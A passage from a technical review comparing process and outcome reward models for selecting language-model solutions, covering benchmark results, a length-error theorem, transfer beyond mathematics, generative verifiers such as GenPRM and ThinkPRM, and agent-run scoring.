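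| Version | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 54.96 |
| 20 scores, plain average | 55.35 |
| Reliability weights only | 55.74 |
| Shift towards lower scores only | 55.87 |
| Both | 56.50 |

Each part adds about half a point or less to the plain average, and together they add 1.15 points. But accuracy fell as low as 55.19% with less suitable settings, and the team reports these tuning results on the same four benchmarks as the main comparison.

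The shift towards lower scores also does not directly measure the change of generator. It has an effect only where the 20 scores disagree. If they all overestimate a step by the same amount, the adjusted score is too high by that amount as well. This may not matter for selection, since overestimating every candidate equally leaves their order unchanged. The method helps with ranking if the scores disagree most on the candidates that the PRM overrates most.

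Unlike BetaPRM in its original test, BayesianPRM also clearly improved step-error detection, raising F1 on VisualProcessBench from 59.79 to 62.23. Qiao and colleagues also measured the mean squared error between each PRM's scores and the observed success rates. BetaPRM's error was larger than the standard PRM's (0.225 against 0.209), but it was slightly better at selection.

In these experiments, a different team also tested BetaPRM. It gained 0.69 points over the standard PRM with InternVL3-8B as the generator, but only 0.11 points with Qwen3-VL-8B. BayesianPRM gained 0.81 points with Qwen3-VL-8B, about half its gain with InternVL3-8B. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the standard PRM was almost level with majority voting, at 52.24% against 52.19%.

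## Do process reward models keep their advantage outside mathematics?

PRMs have no consistent advantage over ORMs outside mathematics. In the most controlled comparison, Lee and colleagues found that a discriminative PRM selected better answers than a discriminative ORM on mathematics problems, but the two performed about equally well across 14 subjects from law to engineering. An ORM that wrote out a check before giving its verdict did better than either. Labeling could also explain the change, because humans labeled the steps in mathematics and a language model labeled them in the other subjects.

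### Four verifiers from one base model

Many earlier studies compared ORMs and PRMs that had different base models or were trained on different solutions. Lee and colleagues trained four verifiers from the same base model: a discriminative ORM, a discriminative PRM, and a generative version of each. The discriminative PRM ranks solutions by their lowest step score.

To train the generative verifiers, the team prompted QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to write checks of the training solutions, and kept only the checks whose verdict matched the known label. For the generative ORM, the verdict is a single "Yes" or "No" about the whole solution. For the generative PRM, the verdict marks each step as correct or incorrect, stopping at the first incorrect one, and ends with "Yes" if every step is correct and "No" otherwise. Both kinds of check go through the solution step by step, but the generative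 ORM's training checks had to be right only about the solution as a whole.

At test time, a generative verifier writes M checks of a solution x. The score is the average probability of "Yes" at the point where the verdict comes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{p_i(\text{Yes})}{p_i(\text{Yes}) + p_i(\text{No})}$$

The team used 16 checks in mathematics and 10 elsewhere. Writing these checks is slow, so the generative ORM took 0.0571 seconds per solution, compared with 0.0005 for either discriminative verifier.

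The mathematics verifiers were trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labeled data set. The other verifiers were trained on 84,098 solutions to questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option multiple-choice questions. Its 14 subjects include law, psychology, history and health, as well as mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the solutions, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labeled their steps.

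### What changed outside mathematics

In mathematics, each verifier chose from 16 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, which did worse than majority voting when the base model had only 1.5 billion parameters. The generative verifiers did better than the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM slightly beat the generative PRM.

The MMLU-Pro experiment used a 14-billion-parameter base model and solutions from five generators. The table shows the percentage of 2,063 test questions on which each method chose a correct answer from 16 candidates.

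| Generator | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
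| Mean | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 |

The two discriminative verifiers differ by 0.2 points on average, or about four questions. The generative ORM has the highest accuracy with every generator and averages more than three points above the other verifiers. The ranking was the same with two smaller base models. One of these, Qwen3-8B, was not trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, unlike the other base models.

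Lee and colleagues' description of the generative PRM as "not competitive" is fair when it is compared with the generative ORM, but too harsh when it is compared with the discriminative verifiers. With four candidates, the generative PRM averaged 60.9%, behind the discriminative PRM at 62.1% and the discriminative ORM at 62.5%. With 16 candidates, it had caught up, and it beat both discriminative verifiers on solutions by Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B.

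The team also applied the MMLU-Pro verifiers to three specialised benchmarks without further training. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the generative ORM again did best. On MedQA (medical exam questions) and LEXam (law exam questions), both generative verifiers clearly beat both discriminative ones, probably because writing out a check draws more on what the base model already knows about medicine or law. An experiment that trained and tested verifiers on one MMLU-Pro subject at a time supports this explanation. Selection accuracy dropped sharply for the discriminative verifiers but only modestly, if at all, for the generative ones.

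Part of the ORM's disadvantage in mathematics may come from its training data. Most solutions in PRM800K reach a wrong answer, so OpenAI trained its own ORM on other solutions. Lee and colleagues used PRM800K for both verifiers and gave a solution the outcome label 1 only if every human step label was positive. Their discriminative ORM was therefore probably trained on few positive examples, and its labels did not come from final answers. On MMLU-Pro, the outcome labels did come from final answers, and the solutions were ordinary samples. The ORM's training thus improved between the two settings, while the PRM went from human step labels to automatic ones. Either change could have closed the gap.

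The answer format also differs. With ten options, a solution with faulty reasoning can reach the right answer by luck about a tenth of the time, so a PRM that rejects flawed solutions can improve selection accuracy less.

### Do PRMs reject solutions that recover from a mistake?

Lee and colleagues suggest that PRMs fail on solutions that contain a mistake and later correct it. A discriminative PRM that ranks by the lowest step score ranks such a solution low, however good its other steps are. The generative PRM stops checking at the mistake, so it never reaches the correction.

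To test this, the team used the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that have a correct final answer but at least one wrong step. Both PRMs did especially badly at classifying these answers as correct. A larger base model improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse.

The Qwen team used these same 521 solutions to measure how often PRMs detect flawed reasoning. A PRM succeeded in that evaluation by marking the mistake, but this test requires it to accept the solution anyway. A larger PRM may do worse on this test because it finds more of the mistakes. The result is a good reason to prefer ORMs when only the answer matters, but it doesn't show that the PRMs misjudged the steps.

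The set also mixes different kinds of solutions. In some, the model may correct its own error, while in others two errors cancel out or an unjustified assumption happens to be true. ProcessBench can't separate these cases because it records only the position of the first mistake. Its solutions come from open models from 2024, most of which seldom corrected themselves, so self-corrections are probably a minority.

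Every solution in this test has a right answer, so a verifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score. But replacing all steps except the last with steps from other solutions lowered the ORMs' scores considerably, and more so for the larger base model. The ORMs were evidently using the earlier steps and had not simply memorised the answers. It is unclear whether they recognised a correction or overlooked the mistake. Their training labels in mathematics marked any solution with a wrong step as incorrect, so they had not learned from those labels to accept solutions that recover from a mistake.

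### Does a PRM's error grow with the length of a solution?

A longer solution gives a PRM more chances to misjudge a step. Lee and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step t is correct if all earlier steps are, and let $\hat u_t$ be the PRM's estimate. The proof assumes that a right final answer requires every step to be correct, so the probability of a right answer is the product of the $u_t$. The PRM multiplies its own estimates. On a logarithmic scale, the errors add up:

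$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\log \hat u_t - \log u_t\right)$$

Each error consists of an average bias and random noise. The theorem assumes that the variance of the noise, averaged over the steps, is at least σ². Errors may partly cancel, but only between steps at most k positions apart, and the covariance of such a pair is never below −ρ. A solution of T steps has at most kT such pairs, and each counts twice in the variance of a sum. The variance of the total is therefore at least Tσ² − 2kρT. Bias can only add to the expected squared error, so

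$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta^2\right] \;\geq\; \left(\sigma^2 - 2k\rho\right) T$$

If σ² is greater than 2kρ, the squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. If the errors are unbiased and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, the typical error on the log scale is 0.22 for five steps (a factor of about 1.25 in the score) and 0.45 for 20 (a factor of about 1.56). For the generative PRM, randomness in the wording of the check adds variance τ² per step, which raises the bound.

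For an ORM, the corresponding theorem bounds the expected squared log-error by

$$\tau_{\text{ORM}}^2 + \beta_{\text{ORM}}^2$$

where the first term limits the variance of the noise and the second is the average squared bias. This bound does not contain T because the theorem assumes that the variance limit is the same for every length. The independence from length is thus an assumption, and the theorem doesn't derive it from how ORMs work. An ORM that has to judge 100 steps at once could also make larger errors than one that judges five. The proof sets no limit on how the bias changes with length either.

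#### From errors in the score to errors in selection

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the candidates, so errors change the choice only when they differ enough between candidates to reverse a ranking. These differences can also grow with length. Suppose two 20-step solutions differ in one step, whose true probability is 0.9 in one solution and 0.1 in the other. If the noise from the example above is normally distributed and independent between the solutions, the PRM would put them in the wrong order in less than 0.1% of comparisons. With 80 steps, the rate would be about 4%. The theorem therefore describes a real risk for long solutions, but a growing error can leave selection almost unchanged over a wide range of lengths.

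The proof also multiplies the step scores, whereas the main experiments use the minimum. With the minimum, errors don't add up the same way, because the log-error of the lowest score can be no larger than the largest error of any single step. Long solutions still have more false alarms, but through a different mechanism from the one in the proof. The generative PRM in the experiments uses neither rule, and its score is the probability of a final "Yes".

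A comparison of aggregation rules provides a rough test. If accumulated error were the main problem, a rule that doesn't accumulate it should help. These are the discriminative PRM's accuracies with 16 candidates, averaged over the five generators:

| Minimum | Product | Last step | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.4 | 65.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 |

The last step's score involves no accumulation, and averaging tends to cancel independent errors, but both rules did worse than the product. Avoiding accumulation brought no visible benefit, though this does not refute the theorem because both rules have other weaknesses.

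#### The evidence on length

For each verifier, Lee and colleagues also correlated the average number of solution steps in a subject with the verifier's gain over majority voting in that subject. The approximate 95% intervals below assume 14 independent subjects.

| Verifier | Correlation with length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 0.316 | −0.26 to 0.73 |
| Discriminative PRM | −0.058 | −0.57 to 0.49 |
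| Generative ORM | 0.399 | −0.17 to 0.77 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 | −0.86 to −0.11 |

Only the generative PRM has an interval that excludes zero. Length and the gain from selection are almost unrelated for the discriminative PRM, the verifier to which the theorem applies most directly.

The team found a clearer effect in outcome verification, where each verifier judged single solutions with a cut-off of 0.5. Both PRMs fell considerably behind the ORMs as solutions grew from one or two steps to as many as 162. Scoring all long solutions too low hurts a verifier under a fixed cut-off but not in selection, so the two results are compatible if PRMs underrate long solutions in general but still rank them fairly well against one another.

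### Noisy labels and missing examples

Poor step labels are another possible cause. Lee and colleagues randomly reversed some of the human labels in PRM800K, trained PRMs on the altered data, and measured how well they judged final answers on GSM8K. The discriminative PRM got much worse as the noise increased, while the generative PRM was more robust.

The step labels on MMLU-Pro have systematic errors. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was given the correct answer and asked to find the first "bad" step. Its instructions defined a step as bad if it was incorrect, off-topic, led to a dead end or took significant effort to verify. A sound but terse legal argument could therefore get the same label as a false statement. A PRM can learn such errors as if they were part of the task, so random label reversals are a poor model of them.

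The team relabeled the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which replaced about 60% of the labels. With 16 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the discriminative PRM's selection accuracy from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the discriminative ORM and 70.0% for the generative ORM. Better labels may therefore give the PRM a small lead over the discriminative ORM, but the gain is uncertain. It disappeared with four candidates, and the original PRM scored 0.7 points lower in the main results than in this test.

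The team proposes that the generative PRM also suffered because filtering removed too many long solutions from its training data. To be kept, a check of a 20-step solution has to agree with many more labels than a check of a five-step one. If QwQ-32B agreed with each label 95% of the time, independently, filtering would keep 77% of the checks for error-free five-step solutions but only 36% for error-free 20-step solutions. Across MMLU-Pro, filtering kept 28.0% of the checks for the generative PRM and 51.1% of those for the generative ORM. In engineering, where solutions are long, it kept only 13.5% of the PRM's checks.

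The training solutions left after filtering were therefore shorter than the test solutions. The team measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average shift needed to make one set of lengths match the other. The distance was 0.2 steps before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the generative ORM's training set and 3.1 for the generative PRM's. Subjects with a larger distance also tended to gain less from the generative PRM, with a correlation of −0.625. This correlation is probably not independent of the one with length, because filtering removes the most examples in subjects with long solutions.

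Filtering seems to explain only a little of the PRM's deficit. When the team relaxed the rule so that a check had to match the solution's outcome but did not have to put the first mistake at the labeled step, the share of surviving checks rose to 45.5% and the distance fell to 2.0 steps. Selection accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, to 64.8%, still more than five points behind the generative ORM. Since the two verifiers now learn from checks that meet similar requirements, the remaining difference may come from the form of the PRM's check. It has to end as soon as one step seems wrong, while the ORM can reconsider that step in light of what follows.

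Lee and colleagues list several limitations. All four verifiers learned by imitating examples, without reinforcement learning. This gap is notable because Fan and colleagues' TIPS greatly improved step-error detection in some models. The team also trained only a small set of added weights in each model, a method called LoRA, but expects the overall pattern to hold with full training. The verifiers could not use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Lee and colleagues recommend a discriminative PRM if solutions are short, labels are clean and speed matters, and a generative ORM if subjects vary or solutions are long.

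### Do step labels from mathematics help in science and code?

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested whether a PRM with step labels only in mathematics also works in other domains. They used models from the GLM family and trained both an ORM and a PRM on a mixture of mathematics, code and general chat. The PRM learned from Monte Carlo step labels for mathematics and from the same outcome labels as the ORM for everything else.

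On MATH-500, the PRM chose better than the ORM from 64 candidates at every model size. Outside mathematics, the result depended on model size. The 9-billion-parameter PRM did better than the ORM on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but worse on GPQA. The 32-billion-parameter PRM did worse than the ORM on LiveCodeBench and better on GPQA. If the mathematics labels had a consistent effect, its direction should not change with model size. In tests with a second generator, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the smaller PRM again did poorly on GPQA.

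Hou and colleagues conclude that developers should collect step labels for every kind of task they care about. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, however, the discriminative PRM had step labels in all 14 subjects and still only matched the ORM. Labels for the right subject may be necessary, but they also have to be good enough to add information beyond the final answers.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, report more successful transfer. They trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, both from Qwen2.5-72B. The mathematics data came from PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd*, and included only solutions for which several language models agreed on where the mistake was. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks. The PRMs and the vote chose from eight candidates, or four for QwQ-32B-Preview.

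| Generator | One sample | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM did slightly better than the code PRM for each generator, although it had no training on code. The largest gain was on LiveCodeBench with the 7B generator, where the mathematics PRM solved 22.6% of the problems, compared with 18.7% for the code PRM and 15.6% for voting. The gains were smaller with stronger generators. With QwQ-32B-Preview, both PRMs did worse than voting on BigCodeBench, one of the four benchmarks.

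These results are good evidence that skill learned in mathematics can carry over to code. They don't show that the PRM kept an advantage over an ORM, because the comparison didn't include one. An ORM built from the same 72-billion-parameter model and trained on mathematics might have transferred equally well. Voting is also a weak baseline for code, since two correct programs are rarely identical. And the mathematics PRM may have beaten the code PRM because its labels were cleaner, not because mathematics is better preparation.

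To explain the transfer, Chen and colleagues measured which of a language model's weights matter most for each response. By this measure, the mathematics and code responses that the PRMs selected were more similar to one another (30.95) than unselected ones were (26.75). In an example from the paper, responses that reconsider an earlier idea got higher scores. The PRMs may therefore have learned to favor a careful style of reasoning that correlates with correct answers in both fields. This preference would help them select code responses even if they couldn't tell whether a particular line is correct.

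### Questions about images

Tests on images contradict the idea that PRMs have an advantage only in mathematics. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, the PRM condition was ahead only on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs. The ORM condition was slightly ahead on four benchmarks, which consist mainly of mathematics or other formal reasoning.

The lead on RealWorldQA is weak evidence for a claim about PRMs. It amounts to about 13 questions, and judging helped little on this benchmark. Even with 16 candidates to choose from, only four of the seven judges achieved higher accuracy than a single GPT-4o response.

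On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the team separated questions that rely mainly on the text from those that rely mainly on the image. This difference mattered far more than how the scores were combined.

| Method | Mainly text | Mainly image |
|---|---|---|
| Single response, no judge | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| Last step's score | 62.2 | 49.0 |
| All step scores | 62.0 | 48.9 |

Both conditions gained about three points on text and lost about two on images. A judge that misreads a diagram will probably misjudge any step that relies on it, and a more detailed score cannot correct that.

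### Open-ended tasks without an answer key

All the comparisons so far used questions with a checkable answer. In the first version of their paper, Lee and colleagues warned that their results might not extend to open-ended writing. Such writing has no final answer to check, so there is no obvious way to compute Monte Carlo labels for it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenPRM*, a different group from the Qwen team, found a way round this by letting existing ORMs take the place of the key. These ORMs had learned from human or automated preferences between responses. The team sampled 64 responses to each prompt, and the ORMs scored every response. A program then split the responses into sentences and merged those that were nearly identical, which turned the responses into a tree with shared beginnings. The value of a sentence P is the average reward of all responses that pass through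 it:

$$V(P) = \frac{1}{|L(P)|}\sum_{k \in L(P)} R_k$$

Here L(P) is the set of those responses and $R_k$ is the reward of response k. If two responses that continue from one sentence have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and two that continue from an alternative sentence have rewards of 0.4 and 0.2, the sentences get values of 0.8 and 0.3. The new model, OpenPRM, learns to score the first sentence above the second. This resembles Monte Carlo labeling, but it reuses finished responses instead of generating new completions at every step.

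The fairest comparison is between copies of the same model trained further on either pairs of steps or pairs of whole responses. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

| Starting model | Before | Trained on whole responses | Trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternRM | 87.6 | 88.4 | 91.1 |
| FsfairX | 84.4 | 87.7 | 89.4 |
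| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 86.8 | 87.2 |

Training on steps improved the score each time, by 0.4 to 2.7 points. The step values come entirely from outcome scores, so this is evidence that dividing outcome information among the steps can improve a reward model even without new judgments about them. But RewardBench uses pairs of responses, and choosing the better of two is easier than finding the best of many.

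Zhang and colleagues compared OpenPRM with majority voting for selecting among 16 responses on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MATH. Across three generators, OpenPRM was more accurate in eight of nine comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, for example, it reached 50.5%, compared with 43.4% for voting. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on GPQA, where OpenPRM reached 49.8% and voting reached 51.4%. Gains were smaller on open-ended tasks, where voting is impossible and the baseline is a single response. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares chat responses, OpenPRM raised the three generators' win rates by 1.2 to 3.4 points.

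OpenPRM also selected better than InternRM, the ORM it started from, as the number of candidates rose to 128. But it had additional training data, so the steps may not explain all of the improvement. Some of it may come from a weaker preference for long responses. The correlation between reward and length was 0.37 for InternRM and 0.05 for OpenPRM.

The same study casts doubt on the assumption that an ORM's error does not grow with length. The team gave three ORMs the beginning of each response, then progressively more of it. On easy chat prompts, accuracy rose as the ORMs received more text. On harder chat and reasoning prompts, it rose at first and then fell, so the ORMs judged some responses less accurately when they saw the full text than when they saw only the opening sentences.

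## Do step scores help when the solver or the verifier is a strong reasoning model?

Feng and colleagues found that step scores from a separate PRM added almost nothing to majority voting when the solvers were two strong reasoning models from early 2025. Selection was somewhat better when the models judged their own solutions. Reasoning models are more useful as verifiers, because they can check each step in writing before giving a score. This makes the difference between an ORM and a PRM less clear. Recent verifiers for software agents rank whole runs, even when they also examine the steps.

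### Reranking solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1

Feng and colleagues sampled up to 64 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad. They compared majority voting with two kinds of Best-of-N selection. One ranked solutions by their lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best step-error detector among the eleven PRMs that the Qwen team compared. The other, which they call Self-PRM, had the solver judge its own solutions. The table converts their percentages for 32 samples into numbers of problems solved.

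| Solver | Test | Majority vote | External PRM | Self-judging | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 26 | 26 | 27 | 28 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 (30) | 23 | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| QwQ-32B | CNMO 2024 (18) | 15 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 (30) | 26 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 (30) | 23 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | CNMO 2024 (18) | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

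The team tested 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples, which gives 24 combinations of solver, test and sample size. The external PRM beat the vote in two of them, lost in five and tied in 17. With 64 samples it tied on every test. Self-judging beat the vote in 13 combinations and tied in the other 11.

Most of these differences are a single problem, which is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 5.6 on CNMO. For example, QwQ-32B scored 90.0% on AIME 2024 with self-judging and 86.7% with voting, which is 27 problems against 26. Over all three tests, self-judging solved three more problems than voting for QwQ-32B and two more for DeepSeek-R1. If the two methods were equally good and differed on only three problems, all three would favor the same method a quarter of the time. The 24 combinations also reuse the same 78 problems, so they are not independent evidence.

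Some of the published figures cannot be right as they stand. With eight QwQ-32B samples on AIME 2025, majority voting scores 76.7% and pass@8 is 73.3%, but majority voting cannot exceed pass@8 on the same samples. On a test this small, an error of one problem is as large as most of the effects.

The PRM had little room to help, since the vote missed a right answer among the 32 samples on only seven of the 78 problems. It may also have been a poor match for these solvers, because reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, and ranking by the lowest step score still penalizes a solution for a mistake it later fixes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus across different solvers can outperform PRMs.

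### Why did self-judging do better?

Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's own judgments fit its way of reasoning better than an external PRM's do. But the models that judged their own solutions, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were also better judges in general, with F1 scores of 83.7 and 83.5 on ProcessBench compared with 78.3 for the PRM. They also reason in writing before they answer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of step scores or of judging one's own work. Having each model judge the other's solutions would separate self-judgment from general strength. Asking for a single verdict on each solution would show whether the step judgments mattered.

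Self-judging may also work partly because the model attempts the problem again. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues gave models their own solutions to use as references when judging ProcessBench solutions. The F1 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, rose from 45.1 to 58.8. (The paper prints an average of 63.9, but its four component scores average 58.8.) QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 fell slightly, to 83.0 and 81.1. The team's explanation is that reinforcement learning had already taught these two models to judge reasoning. A simpler possibility is that they already solve the problem while judging, so their own reference solution adds nothing.

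Feng and colleagues also examined hard problems on which models accepted many of their own wrong solutions. On one CNMO problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, but only two of the 55 were right. Its precision was therefore 3.6%, slightly below the 4.7% expected from choosing at random, since three of the 64 solutions were right. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its 64 solutions to the same problem, and ten of the 39 were right. Its precision of 25.6% was also slightly below chance, since 19 of its 64 solutions (29.7%) were right, though Feng and colleagues take it as a sign of more reliable self-judgment.

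Pooling all the problems they list gives a fairer comparison:

| Solver | Problems listed | Right among all solutions | Right among accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 12 | 18 of 768 (2.3%) | 6 of 174 (3.4%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 107 of 896 (11.9%) | 37 of 202 (18.3%) |

In both cases, an accepted solution was about 1.5 times as likely to be right as a random one. So DeepSeek-R1's precision was higher because its solutions were better, and these results don't show that it was better at judging them. The list probably makes both models look worse than they are, because it seems to consist mostly of failures. For QwQ-32B, it contains exactly as many problems as self-judging got wrong with 64 samples.

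### How a generative verifier turns a written check into a score

A generative verifier writes out a check and then gives a verdict. Lee and colleagues scored each solution by the verifier's probability of "Yes" at the verdict, averaged over several checks of the whole solution.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, apply this to each step and add program execution. For step t, the verifier writes an analysis and a short program. The system runs the program and appends its output to the text, and only then does the verifier give its verdict. The score of step t is the average over M such checks:

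$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem, steps } 1,\dots,t,\; c_i,\; o_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the text of the i-th check up to this step, and $o_i$ is the output of its programs. In the tank example, candidate A adds 1/4 and 1/2 and gets 2/6. A program would print 3/4, and the probability of "Yes" should then be close to zero. If seven checks give 0.02 and the verifier misreads the output in an eighth, giving 0.90, the average is still low, at 0.13.

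GenPRM derives its training labels from final answers. It estimates the chance of success before and after each step by completing the solution many times, then divides the second estimate by the first. A step counts as correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. If the chance of success is 0.50 before a step, a drop to 0.45 passes and a drop to 0.30 fails. The usual hard label would accept both steps, since some completions still succeed. GenPRM then discards every solution on which QwQ-32B's judgments differ from these labels, which removes about half the data and leaves 23,000 examples.

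Most of the improvement in step-error detection came from writing out the reasoning. These are results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| What the verifier does before its verdict | Checks per step | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 60.0 |
| Writes and runs a program | 8 | 69.6 |
| Writes an analysis | 8 | 78.8 |
| Writes an analysis, then writes and runs a program | 1 | 75.2 |
| Writes an analysis, then writes and runs a program | 8 | 80.5 |

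With eight checks, this model overtook Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which is ten times its size and scored 78.3. The choice of labels mattered less, as using hard labels instead of ratios lowered F1 by 2.0 points with either one check or eight.

### Training a reasoning model to check steps

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed far less data. They found that reasoning models without special training are unreliable judges. Changing a few words of the prompt moved F1 by up to three or four points. Some models never gave a usable verdict because they started solving the problem themselves or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

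To fix this, the team had QwQ-32B-Preview write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a check only if it labeled every step in the required format, matched every human label and was not too long. Training the verifier, ThinkPRM, took only a thousand of these checks, covering about 8,000 step labels. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points of F1. Much of a gain that large must come from learning to finish with a valid verdict.

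The comparison model, a discriminative PRM, started from the same base model as ThinkPRM but was trained on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K. On MATH and AIME 2024 problems, ThinkPRM selected answers at least as well as this PRM at every sample size. Its lead was larger in subjects outside its training data. With 32 candidates, it led by 8 points on physics questions from GPQA (about seven of 86 questions), and it led by 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench programming problems (about nine of 200).

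Khalifa and colleagues also describe weaknesses that matter for selection. Scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1 because the model is usually almost certain of its verdict by the time it gives it, so several candidates may have nearly the same score. Averaging several checks helps if they disagree, but not if they all make the same mistake. The verifier also becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong once it has marked one as wrong. Errors in step scores are then not independent, and multiplying or averaging the scores counts the same suspected error more than once.

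In ScalePRM, Rahman and colleagues label each step by a majority vote among 16 checks, without an answer key. They then train on a check that agrees with the majority on every step. Suppose ten of the 16 checks reject only step 3, four reject only step 2, and two find no mistake. A vote on the overall verdict gives "No", but a check chosen at random from those with that verdict would reject step 2 in four cases out of 14. Voting on each step always selects a check that rejects step 3.

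On 75 solutions the team annotated by hand, labels from step-level voting agreed with the human labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The resulting verifier scored an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above both the 66.4 from labels made with reference answers and the 66.6 from voting on the overall verdict.

The ThinkPRM and GenPRM results don't show whether step scores beat outcome scores. Zhao and colleagues report that GenPRM was better at selecting solutions than earlier PRMs on four mathematics benchmarks, and that its lead grew with more checks and more candidates. But both papers compared their verifiers with other PRMs or with voting, not with a generative ORM trained from the same base model. Lee and colleagues included such an ORM, and it matched or beat their generative PRM.

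### Is a verifier that checks steps in writing still an outcome model?

With discriminative verifiers, the names ORM and PRM describe both the training labels and the output. Generative verifiers separate these, as four examples show:

| Verifier | Training labels | Written check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative ORM of Lee and colleagues | Whether the solution is right | Step by step | Verdict on the whole solution |
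| ScalePRM, as used for reinforcement learning | Majority vote on each step | Step by step | Verdict on the whole solution |
| ThinkPRM | Human step labels | Step by step | Verdict at the end of the check |
| GenPRM | Monte Carlo step labels, filtered by a judge | Step by step, with programs | Verdict on each step |

All four examine the steps, so calling a generative verifier an outcome model no longer means that it ignores them. The name still means that the verifier was trained on final answers, so it can learn to accept a flawed solution with the right answer. A verifier trained on step labels learns to reject such a solution.

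Rahman and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results show that a verifier's written explanations can help train a solver even when the reward is only the final verdict. They compared a verifier that gave only a verdict, one that labeled each step first, and one that also explained each label. The solver's average accuracy on MATH-500 and two AIME tests was 33.5%, 34.0% and 41.1%, respectively, so nearly all of the gain came from the explanations. Yet the verifier with explanations was slightly worse at locating mistakes, with a ProcessBench F1 of 65.7 against 67.5 without them. This experiment concerns training, not selection, but it is another case in which a verifier became more useful without getting better at detecting step errors.

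Step labels can still improve the checks that a verifier learns from. Khalifa and colleagues had 128,000 training examples when they kept checks that matched the final answer and ignored the other step labels. Requiring every step label to match left 65,000, but the verifier trained on this smaller set was clearly better. A check can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and requiring the steps to match removes many such checks. They tested the verifiers in a step-by-step search, which involves judging unfinished solutions, so the benefit may be smaller when a verifier chooses among finished ones.

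### Scoring whole agent runs

An AI agent works on a task by issuing commands, reading their output and changing files. A run can contain hundreds of these actions, and many aren't clearly correct or incorrect. Opening the wrong file, for example, wastes time but does no harm. Two runs also rarely produce identical results, so majority voting is seldom possible.

Papers on agents use "process reward model" for different things. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which concerns data analysis, a step consists of the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. The PRM scores each step, and the run's score is the sum or mean of these scores. With a sum, length can outweigh quality. For example, ten steps at 0.6 total 6.0, while five steps at 0.9 total 4.5. The PRM in *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which concerns software, rates the finished run against a list of weighted criteria and gives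 no step scores. Its score can separate two failed runs by how close each came to the fault, but it is a single score for a complete solution, like an ORM's.

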